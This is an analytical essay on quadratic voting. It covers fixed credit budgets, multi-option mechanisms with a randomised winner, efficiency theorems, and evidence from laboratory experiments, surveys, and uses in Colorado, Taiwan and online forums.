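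At the resting point of Hylland and Zeckhauser's scheme, no small change can benefit everyone. Each citizen does best to ask for changes in proportion to what a little more of each good is worth to her. The scheme rests when these requests cancel, which means that the marginal values, each scaled to fit a citizen's budget, add up to zero for every good. If a small change benefited everyone, the scaled benefits would add up to more than zero. But the argument assumes that people don't manipulate the steps toward the resting point. Posner and Weyl wrote in 2017 that nobody had proved that the scheme works when voters act strategically and don't know one another's preferences.

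For yes-or-no issues, suppose a voter has B credits and puts the pivotality of her votes on issue k at p_k. Another vote on that issue costs her about 2v_k credits and is worth 2p_k u_k to her, so another credit is worth p_k u_k / v_k. If this were higher on one issue than on another, she would move credits to it. Her best allocation therefore makes it equal to the same number, λ, on every issue:

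v_k = p_k u_k / λ.

She has no reason to leave credits unspent, so the squares of her votes add up to B. This determines λ:

λ = √((p₁²u₁² + p₂²u₂² + …) / B).

In other words, she multiplies each value by its pivotality and scales the results so that their squares sum to her budget.

A voter with 100 credits faces two issues that she thinks are equally likely to be close. If her values are 8 and 6, she casts 8 votes on the first issue and 6 on the second, which uses 64 + 36 = 100 credits. Another voter with 100 credits and values of 4 and 3 casts the same ballot. If the first voter instead thinks the second issue is three times as likely to be close, she multiplies 8 by 1 and 6 by 3, which gives 8 and 18. Scaled to use 100 credits, these become about 4.1 and 9.1 votes, so she uses most of her credits on the issue she cares about less.

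The cost in credits still needs to be the square of the votes. If each vote cost one credit, the voter with values of 8 and 6 would put all 100 votes on the first issue when both issues were equally close, because any vote moved to the second would be worth less to her.

Doubling all of a voter's values leaves her ballot unchanged. This removes the advantage of wealth, because being richer raises all her values by the same factor. But it also means that ballots don't reflect how much people care overall. A voter whose life depends on two issues casts the same ballot as one who is mildly interested in them, if both voters value the issues in the same ratio.

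With only one issue, the votes don't reflect how strongly people care. Each of the street's 100 residents would spend all 100 credits and cast ten votes, so the light would lose by 600 to 400, just as it would lose by 60 to 40 under majority rule.

With several issues, a minority can win on the one it cares about most. Suppose there are ten equally close issues. Someone who cares about only one of them can cast ten votes on it, while someone who cares equally about all ten casts about 3.2 votes on each. If everyone on one side of an issue is of the first kind and everyone on the other side is of the second, the first side needs about 24% of the electorate to win. With K issues, it needs a share of

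1 / (1 + √K).

A minority smaller than this loses, no matter how much it has at stake.

### What is a credit worth?

We can estimate how much credits improve on majority rule in a simple case. Suppose a large electorate votes on several equally close issues, and each voter's value on each issue is drawn independently, with every number between −1 and 1 equally likely. The gain a group captures over a coin toss again equals the correlation between votes and values.

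| Number of issues | Expected inefficiency on each issue |
|---|---|
| 1 | 6.7% |
| 2 | 3.1% |
| 3 | 2.0% |
| 10 | 0.5% |

The loss shrinks when the list of issues is long, because someone who cares unusually strongly about one issue probably doesn't care that much about all the others. People's overall concern therefore evens out, and a credit is worth about the same to everybody.

The improvement stops if some people care more about everything. If half the voters cared five times as much about every issue as the other half, the inefficiency would never fall below about 8.4%, however many issues they voted on. That is almost the same as the 8.5% that a fivefold difference in income causes when people vote with money. In this model, the choice between money and credits depends on whether people differ more in wealth or in how much they care about public decisions in general. Someone who believes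 that every citizen is entitled to the same total influence won't think a vote should measure differences in how much people care in general.

Whoever chooses the list of issues also affects how much influence people have. If a voter who values two issues at 8 and 6 faces a third, equally close issue that she values at 10, her votes on the first issue fall from 8 to about 5.7. Someone who doesn't care about the new issue can still spend all her credits on the other two.

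Differences in how close the issues are can distort the result even when everyone cares the same amount overall. Suppose members of three large groups of equal size have values of +8 on the first issue and +6 on the second, while members of two more groups of the same size have values of −10 and 0. The first issue should pass by 24 to 20, and it does if both issues are equally likely to be close. If the second is three times as likely to be close, members of the first three groups move most of their credits there and cast only about 4.1 votes each on the first issue. Members of the other two groups don't care about the second issue, so they still cast ten votes each on the first, and it fails by about 12 to 20.

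In this example, a credit is worth about twice as much to someone in the first three groups, because she has a good use for it on the second issue. λ plays the same role for credits as b does for dollars. When people buy votes with money, their votes understate the preferences of those to whom a dollar is worth a lot. Equal credit budgets do the same to people to whom a credit is worth a lot, who may be those with the most at stake on the other issues.

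### Do the theorems for money carry over to credits?

In their 2018 summary, Lalley and Weyl get around the single-issue problem by letting voters save credits for later. They assume there are many decisions, each too small to change what a saved credit is worth to a voter. Credits then work like money, and each person buys pu votes, with u now measured in credits. They also assume that society considers the initial distribution of credits fair, in the sense that adding up values measured in credits gives the right answer.

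The first assumption fails if voters must spend their credits in one sitting or lose them. It also fails as the last vote approaches, when saved credits are about to become worthless. The second assumption settles by definition whose credits should count for more. People may well accept it when budgets are equal, but it is a judgement about fairness and doesn't follow from the voting rule.

*Fixed-budget and Multiple-issue Quadratic Voting* goes further for the case without saving, concluding that the money-based results "will asymptotically transfer" to fixed budgets. Under the money-based mechanism of Eguia and colleagues, each person's payment shrinks towards zero as the group grows, so any budget limit, however low, would stop affecting people in a large enough group.

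This argument works for a cap on how much money people may spend, but not for credits. In a large group, people spend little money because they would rather keep it. But in the paper's definition of the fixed-budget version, a voter's payoff depends only on the outcome, so she gains nothing by keeping credits. In a city of a million people with the same proportions of supporters and opponents as the street, the light would win by two to one if people bought votes with money in proportion to their values. If they instead had equal budgets of credits and nothing else to vote on, they would spend everything and the light would lose by 60% to 40%. A larger city or a different budget wouldn't change this result. According to the paper, a single election with one credit each is equivalent to one person, one vote.

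The results the paper does prove are mostly about how the rule treats a given set of ballots. One is that an option can lose even if most voters rank it first. In the proof, two voters cast one vote each for one option, and a third casts three votes for the other. Three votes cost nine credits, so if budgets are equal, each of the first two voters leaves at least eight credits unspent. The rules allow this, but voters who cared only about the outcome would have no reason to do it. The example therefore doesn't show that an intense minority would win a two-option vote in equilibrium.

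The paper also gives a method for checking whether any voter could gain by changing her ballot. When there are many options, a voter has an enormous number of possible ballots, but the method examines relatively few of them. With a fixed budget, the time per voter grows with the square of the number of options and with the budget to the power 1.5. This makes it practical to test whether a proposed set of ballots is an equilibrium when voters know one another's preferences. The method doesn't show whether the equilibria are good for the group.

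Posner and Weyl wrote in 2017 that nobody knew whether Lalley and Weyl's theorem extended to a series of yes-or-no votes with an artificial currency. They said any such result would have to use a narrower idea of efficiency, covering only trades among the issues on the list, because the currency can't be spent on anything else. Later work on fixed budgets has not settled the question. A proof would have to cover all the issues at once, since the number of votes a person casts on one issue depends on how close she expects the others to be.

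## Does the result extend to more than two options?

Suppose a club of 300 members is choosing between a northern, a central and a southern site for its clubhouse, with numbers taken from an example by Eguia and colleagues. Half the members live in the north and value the three sites at 3, 2 and 0. The other half live in the south and value them at 0, 2 and 3. The central site has the largest total value, 600 against 450 for each of the others, but it gets no votes if each member casts one vote for her favourite. Each member has a separate value for each option, so changing the outcome from one option to another is worth the difference between the two values, without the doubling used for yes-or-no decisions.

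The simplest way to extend quadratic voting is to let members buy votes for any site and choose the site with the most votes, but then expectations about which sites can win can be self-fulfilling. Suppose everyone expects a race between north and south and buys 0.2 votes for the nearer of the two, giving north and south 30 votes each. A member who wanted to bring the central site level by herself would have to buy 30 votes for 900, and the change would be worth at most 2 to her. So nobody votes for the central site, and the race is between north and south as expected.

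Ordinary elections have the same problem, which the political scientist Maurice Duverger described in 1951. Voters desert a candidate who looks unlikely to win, which makes the candidate unlikely to win. With three options, there can be one such equilibrium for each pair of front-runners, including the pair that leaves out the best option. The chance that a vote changes the outcome also depends on which option the vote is for, whereas a yes-or-no vote has only one contest, so that chance is nearly the same for most voters.

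### The quadratic-transfers mechanism

Eguia and colleagues change the rule in two ways. People can buy votes against any option as well as for it, and the vote totals determine each option's chance of winning instead of deciding the winner outright. A person pays c times the sum of her squared votes, where c is a price set in advance. Four votes for one option, three against another and one for a third cost (16 + 9 + 1)c = 26c. The other voters share her payment equally, as in the usual rebate.

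If V_k is the sum of the votes for option k minus the votes against it, that option wins with probability

e^(V_k) / (e^(V_1) + e^(V_2) + … + e^(V_m)),

where m is the number of options. Suppose three options have totals of 2.8, −1.0 and −1.8. The exponentials are about 16.4, 0.37 and 0.17, which add up to about 17, so the options' chances are about 97%, 2% and 1%. Only the differences between totals matter. A lead of one vote makes an option about 2.7 times as likely to win as its rival, and a lead of five votes makes it about 148 times as likely.

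A voter who knows these chances can work out what to buy. Write p_k for option k's chance and ū for the value she expects from the draw, which is the average of her values weighted by the chances. An extra vote for option k raises its chance at the expense of all the others, and this is worth p_k(u_k − ū) to her. The marginal cost is 2c times the votes she already has on that option, so she buys

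p_k(u_k − ū) / (2c).

She votes for options that are better than the outcome she expects and against those that are worse. *Public Projects with Preferences and Predictions* points out that her votes across all the options add up to zero, because adding the same number to every option's total would increase her payment without changing any option's chance of winning.

The votes are not proportional to her values. Suppose she values three options at 1, 0.9 and 0, and their chances of winning are 2%, 58% and 40%. With c equal to 1, she buys only 0.005 votes for her favourite, but 0.104 for her second choice and 0.108 against the option she likes least. *Fixed-budget and Multiple-issue Quadratic Voting* finds a similar incentive in a version where the option with the highest total wins outright: some voters can gain by rating another option above their true favourite. Letting people vote against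 options can still lead the group to the right choice, though it doesn't make their ballots sincere.

### Why votes against an option help

Suppose the club's members again expect a race between north and south. A northerner now has as much reason to oppose the southern site as to support the northern one, so she buys equal numbers of votes for the northern site and against the southern one. Southerners do the reverse. The votes for and against each site cancel, leaving all three sites with totals of about zero. The central site is then about level with the other two even though nobody voted for it, so members can't keep expecting a two-way race.

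If all three sites are then equally likely to win, each member expects a value of 5/3. The central site is worth 2 to everyone, so everyone buys a few votes for it. The northern site is worth 4/3 more than expected to northerners but 5/3 less than expected to southerners, so the votes against it outnumber the votes for it, and likewise for the southern site. With exactly 150 members of each kind and c equal to 1, the totals are about 2.6 for the central site and −1.3 for each of the others. Eguia and colleagues report that the central site wins with probability above 96%.

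Voters' freedom to choose how many votes to cast against an option also matters. Eguia and colleagues cite work by Roger Myerson on rules that allow negative votes but fix the number of points. Those rules also eliminate the bad two-way races, but they have other equilibria in which several options keep a substantial chance of winning.

### The theorem

As in the yes-or-no model, Eguia and colleagues assume that people's values are independent draws from a known distribution and that money is worth the same to everyone. Each value lies between 0 and 1, and no two options have the same average value. There is also a technical condition that, for each option, there is some chance of drawing a person who values that option and cares almost nothing for the rest. (The club doesn't meet this condition, so its result is a numerical finding and not an instance of the theorem.)

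Let Q₁ be the chance of winning that the vote totals give to the option with the highest average value. The theorem says that in every symmetric equilibrium of a group of N people,

P(Q₁ ≤ 1 − β_N) ≤ β_N,

where β_N shrinks to zero as the group grows. In other words, the votes almost always give this option a chance close to 1. In a large group it is also almost certain to have the largest total value. Each person's votes and payment shrink to zero.

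Everyone who knows the distribution knows which option is probably best, but Eguia and colleagues point out that the group can't rely on a member to choose it, because she might choose her own favourite instead.

The proof must account for differences in pivotality between voters and between options. Voters differ because each person's own purchases change the chances she faces. The random rule limits these changes. Buying 0.01 votes for an option changes its odds against any other option by only about 1%, whatever the vote totals. Eguia and colleagues first show that any voter's pivotality is within a fixed factor of the average, regardless of group size. They then show that pivotality shrinks to zero as the group grows, so everyone buys very few votes and the factor approaches 1.

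The differences between options don't disappear, but in a large group they can't make the wrong option win. Write μ_j for the average value of option j and q_jk for the average of the product of the chances of options j and k, which is high when the contest between them is close. Adding up everyone's purchases gives

V_j ≈ (N / 2c) × the sum of (μ_j − μ_k)q_jk over all other options k.

Suppose that option 1 has the highest average value and option 3 the lowest. Every term for option 1 is positive, so its total is positive, however unequal the pivotalities are. Every term for option 3 is negative. As the group grows, option 1's lead over option 3 becomes so large that option 3 has almost no chance, and the contest between options 2 and 3 matters far less than the contest between options 1 and 2. Option 2 therefore gains a little from its contest with option 3 and loses much more from its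 contest with option 1, so its total is lower than option 1's. The proof is harder for four or more options because it has to show that the best option's own contests stay close enough to attract votes.

The totals of 2.8, −1.0 and −1.8 are roughly what the formula gives for 1,000 people whose average values are 0.6, 0.5 and 0.2, with c equal to 1. *A New Consensus Protocol*, an earlier version of the work by Eguia, Immorlica and colleagues, states that the vote totals rank the options from most to least valued, as they do here. But the totals are a poor measure of how much better one option is than another. The best two options differ by only 0.1 in average value but by 3.8 votes, while the worst two differ by 0.3 in average value but by only 0.8 votes.

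### Why the winner is drawn at random

When a clear lead wins outright, voters have no reason to add to a safe lead. This is why Lalley and Weyl found that a lone extremist in a lopsided electorate could buy enough votes to change the outcome. With the random rule, an extra vote always improves an option's chance of winning, though by less as its lead grows.

If the lead stayed below five votes however large the group, the losing option would always have at least a 0.67% chance of winning. Every voter would then have a reason to buy at least a fixed fraction of a vote per unit of value, and in a group of millions those fractions would add up to a lead of thousands of votes. The lead therefore has to grow with the group. For two options whose average values differ by 0.1, with c equal to 1, the voters' best purchases imply the following.

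| Voters | Lead in votes | Chance that the worse option wins | Expected loss of total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3.3 | 3.5% | 3.5 |
| 100,000 | 7.2 | 0.07% | 7.2 |
| 10 million | 11.4 | 0.001% | 11.4 |

To cancel a lead of 7.2 votes, a person would do best to buy 3.6 votes for one option and 3.6 against the other. She would pay about 26 for an even chance of a change worth at most 1 to her. No one would therefore act as the extremist, and voters no longer need to act on a tiny chance that she exists.

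In exchange, the group accepts that the worse option sometimes wins even when the vote is clear. The chance of this shrinks quickly, but more slowly than the total value at stake grows, so the expected loss in money rises roughly with the logarithm of the group's size. In the extremist equilibrium, the expected loss stays constant. The losing side may find it easier to accept losing a vote than losing a lottery, and a side that won the vote by 7.2 would surely resent losing the lottery.

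At a lower price, people buy more votes and the result is less random, but a large lead is also cheaper to overturn. At c equal to 0.01, a group of about 22,000 with the same average values would have a lead of ten votes if nobody tried to reverse it. An opponent with 1 at stake could then pay about 0.78 for a 92% chance of winning. The theorem still holds at this price, but it doesn't offer much reassurance until the group is larger.

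### Guarantees for smaller groups

The theorem gives no figure for any particular group, but *Public Projects with Preferences and Predictions* gives one for groups whose members know each other's values and don't randomise. It measures the price of anarchy, which is the total value the group can expect in its worst equilibrium, as a share of the value of the best option. A price of anarchy of 1 means that no value is lost.

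For two options, let T be the total value of the better option divided by the largest value that any one person has for either option. If c is half that largest value, there is exactly one equilibrium, and the price of anarchy is at least

1 − (2/T)^(2/5),

or 1/2 if that is higher. The organiser has to know the largest value to set this price. Since the equilibrium is unique, it is also possible to calculate how bad the worst case really is.

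| T | Proved minimum | Actual worst case |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% | 88.5% |
| 100 | 79% | 98.0% |
| 1,000 | 92% | 99.7% |

The proved minimum is well below the result in the actual worst case, which arises when only one of the options has value to anyone. If ten people each value the same option at 1 and the other at 0, they still get the worthless option 11.5% of the time. Each person buys only about 0.1 votes for the good option and 0.1 against the bad one, because she ignores the benefit to the other nine. Majority rule would always give them the option they want.

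A second bound depends on G, the gap between the two options' total values divided by the largest individual value. The better option wins with a probability of at least 1 − (4/G)^(2/3), which is 88% when G is 100. Payments in a group with this G can be small even when its members disagree. If 1,000 people each have 1 at stake, 550 of them are on one side, and c is 1, they pay a total of about 0.55.

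For m options, the proved minimum is only 1/m, which the group could guarantee itself by picking an option at random. *Public Projects with Preferences and Predictions* leaves open whether a better bound exists. A committee choosing among five proposals can therefore look to examples such as the clubhouse, but it has no useful guarantee.

### Beliefs, correlation and collusion

Eguia and colleagues warn that the mechanism may fail in small groups, when people's values are correlated, or when voters collude. As in yes-or-no votes, mistaken beliefs about the electorate do the most harm when they are related to what people want. If they are unrelated, the theorem holds for two options however many people are mistaken, and for more options if the mistaken voters are right about which option is best on average.

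Outside these cases, the result can be much weaker. If all 300 members of the club wrongly believed that nearly everyone preferred the same outer site, the central site's chance of winning would fall from above 96% to about 57%.

Eguia and colleagues also note that a fixed number of people cannot change the result in a large enough group, because the lead eventually becomes too large for them to overturn. The lead grows so slowly that the group may have to be very large. In the group of 10 million in the earlier table, the lead is only 11.4 votes. Eleven opponents with 1 at stake could each buy about 0.61 votes for their option and 0.61 against the other. Each would pay about 0.74 for an 88% chance of reversing the decision, so the plan would be worth it for all of them if nobody else expected it.

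## What have experiments and real votes shown?

Lalley and Weyl's theorems assume that people pay for votes with money they could have kept. Few experiments work this way, because the organiser has to pay participants according to the result and charge them for their votes. Most studies, and the best-known real uses, give voters voice credits instead. Credits are worthless after the vote, so the theorems don't cover these cases.

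### Bidding for money in Zurich

The best evidence on votes bought with money is a laboratory experiment by Goeree and Zhang, who compared their quadratic bidding scheme with majority rule. They put 250 students in Zurich into groups of three or eleven. In each round, a computer assigned each student one of two options to support, with equal chances. It also set the option's value to that student, which was 10 points with a probability of three quarters and 70 points otherwise. Under the bidding scheme, students could bid any whole number from 0 to 10 and received the usual rebate.

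The students played for small amounts of real money. In groups of eleven, 15 points were worth one Swiss franc, so changing the outcome of one round was worth about 9.3 francs to a student with a high value and 1.3 francs to one with a low value. Students earned an average of 43.4 francs for a session of a little over an hour, including 15 francs for turning up.

For the first 20 rounds, students made every decision under both rules, on a split screen. Each group then chose one of the rules by majority vote and used it for another 20 rounds. The table gives the results for the groups that chose bidding. Goeree and Zhang report efficiency on a scale where a coin toss scores zero, and the table shows their figures converted to expected inefficiency.

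| Group size | Price of a bid of b | Groups that chose bidding | Inefficiency under bidding | Inefficiency under majority rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2b²/3 | 4 of 10 | 3.5% | 10.7% |
| 11 | b²/3 | 9 of 10 | 7.6% | 14.5% |
| 11 | 2b²/3 | 9 of 10 | 5.5% | 14.4% |

The majority-rule figures are calculations of how the same groups would have done if everyone had voted for her own side. This assumption is safe because fewer than 1% of the votes cast under majority rule in these rounds were mistakes. Groups may also have chosen bidding because they happened to be good at it, but bidding was also significantly more efficient in the first half of the experiment, when every group used both rules.

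Bidding did much less well in the rounds that matter most to the case for it, where the majority was on one side and the larger total value on the other. Majority rule always chose the wrong side in these rounds, losing all of the achievable value. Bidding lost 22.5% of it at the higher price and 28.5% at the lower one, although the theory predicts almost no loss for these groups.

The small groups were less keen on bidding than the large ones. Some students objected that a person could bid nothing and still collect the rebate, and this is easier to notice in a group of three.

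### Did people buy votes in proportion to their values?

Lalley and Weyl reported that early participants bought too many votes, roughly in proportion to their values, and credited this pattern for the efficient outcomes. They cited a 2013 draft of Goeree and Zhang's work, but the 2016 version doesn't support their description.

Under proportional voting, students with a value of 70 would bid seven times as much as students with a value of 10. Theory predicts this ratio for groups of eleven at the lower price, with bids of 7 and 1. It predicts bids of 5 and 1 in the other groups, where the higher price and the whole-number restriction make exact proportionality impossible. In the groups of three, the average bids were 4.39 and 1.61, a ratio of 2.7. The ratio was also well below the prediction in the groups of eleven. Students with low values bid more than predicted in every version of the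 experiment, while students with high values bid about as much as predicted or less.

A different rule of thumb fits the data better. At the higher price, students with low and high values spent about the same fraction of their value on bids (17% and 18%, judging from the average bids in the groups of three). Spending in proportion to value makes votes proportional to the square root of value, and the square root of 7 is about 2.65, close to the ratio of 2.7 in these groups.

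Half of the groups of eleven faced a price twice as high as the other half, which allows another test of the theory. The theory predicted that the lower price would lead students with high values to bid 7 instead of 5 and leave everyone else at 1, raising the ratio between the bids. But students with low values also bid more when bids were cheaper, and the ratio fell. Goeree and Zhang conclude that the students thought mainly about what a bid cost and much less about their chance of changing the result.

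They also fit a statistical model in which students make random errors and misjudge small chances. If the others in a group of eleven bid as predicted at the lower price, a bid of 1 raises a student's chance of winning from 50% to about 53%. By the model's overall estimate, she acts as though it rose to 62%. A bid of 7 raises her chance to 73%, but she acts as though it rose to 83%. The exaggeration is proportionally much greater for a small bid, so it mostly affects people who have little at stake. A student who misjudged her chances this way but made no random errors would bid about 5.8 instead of 7, and 1.5 instead of 1.

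This kind of misjudgement would persist in a larger electorate, because the model implies that votes rise with roughly the 0.69 power of value whatever the size of the group. Rational voters would vote the same way if v votes cost about v^2.5 instead of v^2. That price gives too much weight to the number of people on each side and too little to how strongly they feel.

### Why the outcome was efficient anyway

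In a group of three, bids don't need to be proportional to values to give the right result. The only difficult case is one student with a high value against two with low values, and she wins if she bids more than twice as much as either of them. At the average bids, she would win by 4.39 to 3.22. The success of bidding in these groups is therefore weak evidence for the theorem.

Groups of eleven require more accurate bids, but not much more. Goeree and Zhang calculate that if every student had bid the average for students with her value, inefficiency would have been at most 2%. Most of the observed loss therefore arose because some students bid far more than others with the same value, and these differences don't average out in a small group.

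Quadratic voting would still work well with compressed bids, where votes rise less than in proportion to value, in a very large electorate that resembled the experiment. Judging by the correlation between votes and values, it would capture about 94% of the possible gain over a coin toss if votes followed the square root of value, compared with 69% under majority rule. Most of the benefit comes from people who care more casting more votes, even if they don't cast the right number.

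This tolerance depends on the symmetry of the experiment, in which supporters of both options had the same mix of high and low values. Suppose 20 people with a value of 70 face 80 people with a value of 10. The minority has more at stake in total, 1,400 to 800. If both sides bid the averages from the groups of three, the minority would lose by about 88 votes to 129. Quadratic voting would then make the same mistake as majority rule in almost every electorate of this kind. Goeree and Zhang planned to test groups with an intense minority on one side, which would be a much harder test of proportional voting than their experiment.

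Overbidding by people with little at stake also affected who benefited. In theory, students with low values and students with high values should both have done better than under majority rule. Those with low values did better in groups of three and groups of eleven. Those with high values did better in groups of three, but in groups of eleven they did no better at the lower price and worse at the higher one. At least in this laboratory, the result was the opposite of the fear that bidding would let a few people with intense preferences exploit everyone else.

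### A field experiment without cash

The other study that Lalley and Weyl cite tested the rule outside the laboratory. Posner and Weyl's 2017 survey lists it as *Purchasing votes without cash*, by Cárdenas, Mantilla and Zárate (2014). The theorems don't require people to buy votes with money, but people must give up something they would rather keep, such as their time. If the currency in this experiment had no other use, the experiment belongs with the studies of voice credits.

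Lalley and Weyl report the same proportional overbuying in this experiment. Outside a laboratory, such a finding depends on how researchers measure people's values, because they can't assign them. It would support the theory's prediction that people vote in proportion to their values, but not its explanation. In the theory, people buy votes proportionally because they correctly judge the chance that another vote will change the outcome and respond to it. Systematic overbuying suggests that people misjudge that chance or don't respond to it as the theory assumes.

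### Credits in surveys

Researchers have studied voice credits mainly as a survey method. Surveys usually measure opinions with the Likert scale, which asks respondents how strongly they agree with each of a series of statements. Respondents can choose the strongest answer every time. Crowd Dynamics Lab's *In a nutshell* (2022), a research group's introduction to its work on surveys, explains that adding more points to the scale doesn't reveal how people would trade one thing for another. Ranking the options shows which ones people prefer, but not how much more they like the first than the second.

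A fixed budget of credits forces respondents to choose among issues, and the price of votes affects how they spread those credits. Posner and Weyl cite a 1979 comparison of rating methods in which people who could spend a budget at a flat price spent it only on the issues that interested them most. Under quadratic pricing, the first vote on each issue costs only one credit, so expressing a weak opinion on a minor issue takes little away from a major one.

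No answer to a survey of this kind can change a decision, so respondents have no strategic reason to exaggerate or to save credits for close contests, but also no material reason to answer carefully. The test of such a survey is whether the answers agree with other evidence of what respondents care about.

Quarfoot, von Kohorn and colleagues (2017), in *Quadratic voting in the wild*, randomly assigned people to a Likert survey or a quadratic one. They found initial evidence that the quadratic survey showed the views of the most strongly motivated respondents more clearly. Kevin Slavin, a co-author, had founded a company with Lalley, Weyl and Posner to sell quadratic voting for market research, so independent studies are especially valuable.

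In *I can show what I really like*, Cheng and colleagues (2021) compared survey answers with behaviour, because comparing surveys with one another can't show which is more accurate. In two randomised experiments with online workers, they checked how well each person's answers matched choices with real consequences, including how the person divided donations among causes. Quadratic answers matched these choices more closely than Likert answers did when respondents had enough credits. The size of the budget matters because people can buy only whole votes. Someone with ten credits and ten issues can cast one vote on each, or three on one issue and one on another, but can't express many degrees of concern.

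In a comparison that earlier work lacked, Cavaillé and her co-authors randomly assigned Americans to a Likert survey, a Likert survey followed by questions about how important each issue was to them personally, or a quadratic survey. They then looked at whether people acted on their stated opinions in simple real-world tasks. The second and third surveys were better than the plain Likert survey at identifying people who cared enough to act, and the quadratic survey was the most consistent.

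Cavaillé and her co-authors' explanation is that in a polarised country, some people feel pressure to repeat their party's position on every issue. On a Likert scale, they can agree strongly with every position and call every issue important. With a limited budget, repeating the party line on one issue leaves them fewer votes for the issues they care about.

The success of the importance questions weakens the case for credits, because adding one question per issue to an ordinary survey gives some of the same benefit without asking respondents to think about squares. For a researcher who wants to know which opinions matter to people, the quadratic survey still seems to be a worthwhile improvement over this simpler method.

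### How hard is it to use?

Voting with a quadratic budget takes some mental effort. A respondent with 100 credits who has cast five votes on one issue needs 11 more credits to cast a sixth, and removing her only vote on another issue frees just one. The computer can do the arithmetic, but she still has to compare every issue with all the others, which gets harder as the list grows.

To reduce the burden of voting on long lists, designers built an interface in which people first sort the options into rough groups and then vote, with their remaining credits always on screen. Its users spent longer on each option than people who saw a plain list. The designers interpreted this as a sign of more careful thought, though it could also mean that people found the task harder.

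Wellings (2023), in *Fair and Inclusive Participatory Budgeting*, reports a test of different displays for a vote on public spending, in which bars showed how many tokens people had used. The participants used cumulative voting, where every vote takes one token, and the paper suggests that the findings extend to quadratic voting with some extra explanation. This is doubtful, because the bar grows in step with the number of votes under cumulative voting, but grows with the square of that number under quadratic voting. People are likely to find this mismatch confusing.

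In a pilot vote on local spending in Harlem, 80% of voters said they were satisfied with the process, but around 18% didn't use all their credits, according to RadicalxChange's *Quadratic Voting in New York City*. RadicalxChange, a foundation that Weyl started to promote quadratic voting and related ideas, suggests that some of the voters with credits left over may not have understood the interface, even though the organisers had provided written instructions, a video, a picture of the remaining credits and a reminder before submission.

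Some voters may have left credits unspent for reasons other than confusion. They may have had no opinion on the remaining projects, or too few credits left to buy another vote on the project they wanted. But a voter who cared about any remaining choice gave up influence for no benefit, which the theory of equal budgets assumes nobody does.

### Four California propositions

In *Storable Votes and Quadratic Voting. An Experiment on Four California Propositions*, Casella and Sánchez surveyed two samples of California residents about four initiatives prepared for the state's 2016 ballot. They repeatedly drew electorates from the answers, simulating 10,000 sets of four elections for each sample, to compare majority rule with quadratic voting and storable votes.

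Storable votes, Casella's own proposal, are simpler than quadratic voting. Each voter gets one regular vote on every issue, plus bonus votes to use on any issues she likes. In a large election, the best design gives her just one bonus vote.

Quadratic voting and storable votes both let minorities win some elections and produced higher expected welfare than majority rule. Quadratic voting did better on average. It also produced more minority victories, including more wins over majorities that had more at stake.

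A simple calculation suggests why. Under quadratic voting, a voter with 100 credits and four issues can cast five votes on each issue or ten on a single one. With storable votes, if a bonus vote counts the same as a regular vote, she can cast two votes on her favourite issue and one on each of the others. Both systems let her double her influence on one issue. But the storable-votes majority still casts its regular votes on every issue, so a minority of less than a third can never win. Under quadratic voting, the majority may have spent nearly all its credits on other issues, and even a small minority can then win. This is good if the majority hardly cares about the issue, but bad if it cares a lot and merely cares about another issue even more.

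Casella and Sánchez find that their results hold under several plausible rules of thumb for how people use their votes. The welfare gains are more believable because they don't depend on voters calculating an equilibrium, but for the same reason the study can't show whether voters would calculate one. The theory of equal budgets predicts that voters will shift credits towards the closest contest, but nobody had a reason to do so here because no proposition depended on the answers.

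### Legislators, hackathons and a web forum

The best-known political use was in April 2019, when the Democratic caucus of the Colorado House of Representatives set priorities among 107 bills. Each member had 100 credits. An equal-pay bill came first with 60 votes, about 1.5 for each of the caucus's 41 members. The vote produced a usable ranking, which is hard to get when every member wants to fund her own bills. But we can't tell from it whether the ranking reflected how much members valued the bills, let alone how much their constituents did.

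*Quadratic Voting in Colorado* (Erichsen and Prewitt, 2021) describes several further uses in 2020, which the state organised with RadicalxChange. In January 2024, a Denver judge ruled that legislators had violated the state's open-meetings law by using anonymous quadratic votes to rank bills. The ruling suggests that a legislature may not be free to use secret ballots to protect against collusion.

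Taiwan's Presidential Hackathon, a government competition for ideas to improve public services, began using quadratic voting in 2019 to help choose among proposals. Each voter received 99 credits. Ten votes for one proposal would take 100, so a voter could cast at most nine for her favourite, using 81. The remaining 18 were enough for four votes on a second proposal and one each on two more. The 99-credit limit therefore encourages people who came to support a single project to look at others. The organisers were trying to change how people voted, which may be a good way to run a competition, rather than to measure fixed preferences.

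LessWrong, a web forum about rationality and artificial intelligence, uses a form of quadratic voting in an annual review of its best posts. In the first review, which covered 75 posts from 2018, only 59 of about 430 eligible members (about 14%) voted, even though the members were unusually interested in voting theory. The main thing at stake was recognition for the authors.

These cases show that organisers can explain the rule, collect the votes and get a ranking that people will use. They give much less evidence about whether the ranking is right. In the Zurich laboratory, Goeree and Zhang could check every result against the values they had assigned. Organisers of a caucus or a web forum don't know participants' values, and participants' satisfaction is a poor substitute, because people may enjoy a new way of voting whether or not it leads to better decisions.

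### The test that is missing

None of these studies involved a large electorate with real money at stake and a tiny chance for each voter to change the result, which is the situation the theorems describe. In Zurich, a single vote could raise a student's chance of winning by about three percentage points. For the theory to hold in an electorate of a million, people would have to respond sensibly to chances that they can neither see nor learn from experience.

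For a balanced electorate, such a test is at least possible. Suppose an experimenter recruits 1,000 people online and gives each a value drawn evenly from −$100 to $100. In equilibrium, the average payment for votes would be about 73 cents, which is small but measurable. The experimenter could also vary the size of the electorate to see whether people buy fewer votes when a vote is less likely to change the outcome. But the test would be expensive, because the outcome would have to change people's earnings by $100 on average, and each election would provide only one observation of the group's choice.

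Lopsided electorates are much harder to test. If the values ranged from −$100 to $200, a supporter with $100 at stake would pay less than a tenth of a cent in equilibrium, and an opponent willing to overturn the result would appear in about one in 500 elections. Experimenters could not distinguish such a payment from a rounding error, or afford to repeat the election often enough to observe such opponents.

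Experiments could more easily test whether supporters and opponents misjudge their influence by the same factor, which is crucial in a close vote. The Zurich experiment assigned people to sides at random, so it could not detect a difference that comes from belonging to different parties, reading different news or listening to different campaigns. Any test of whether votes add up correctly would have to let people choose their sides, as real voters do.
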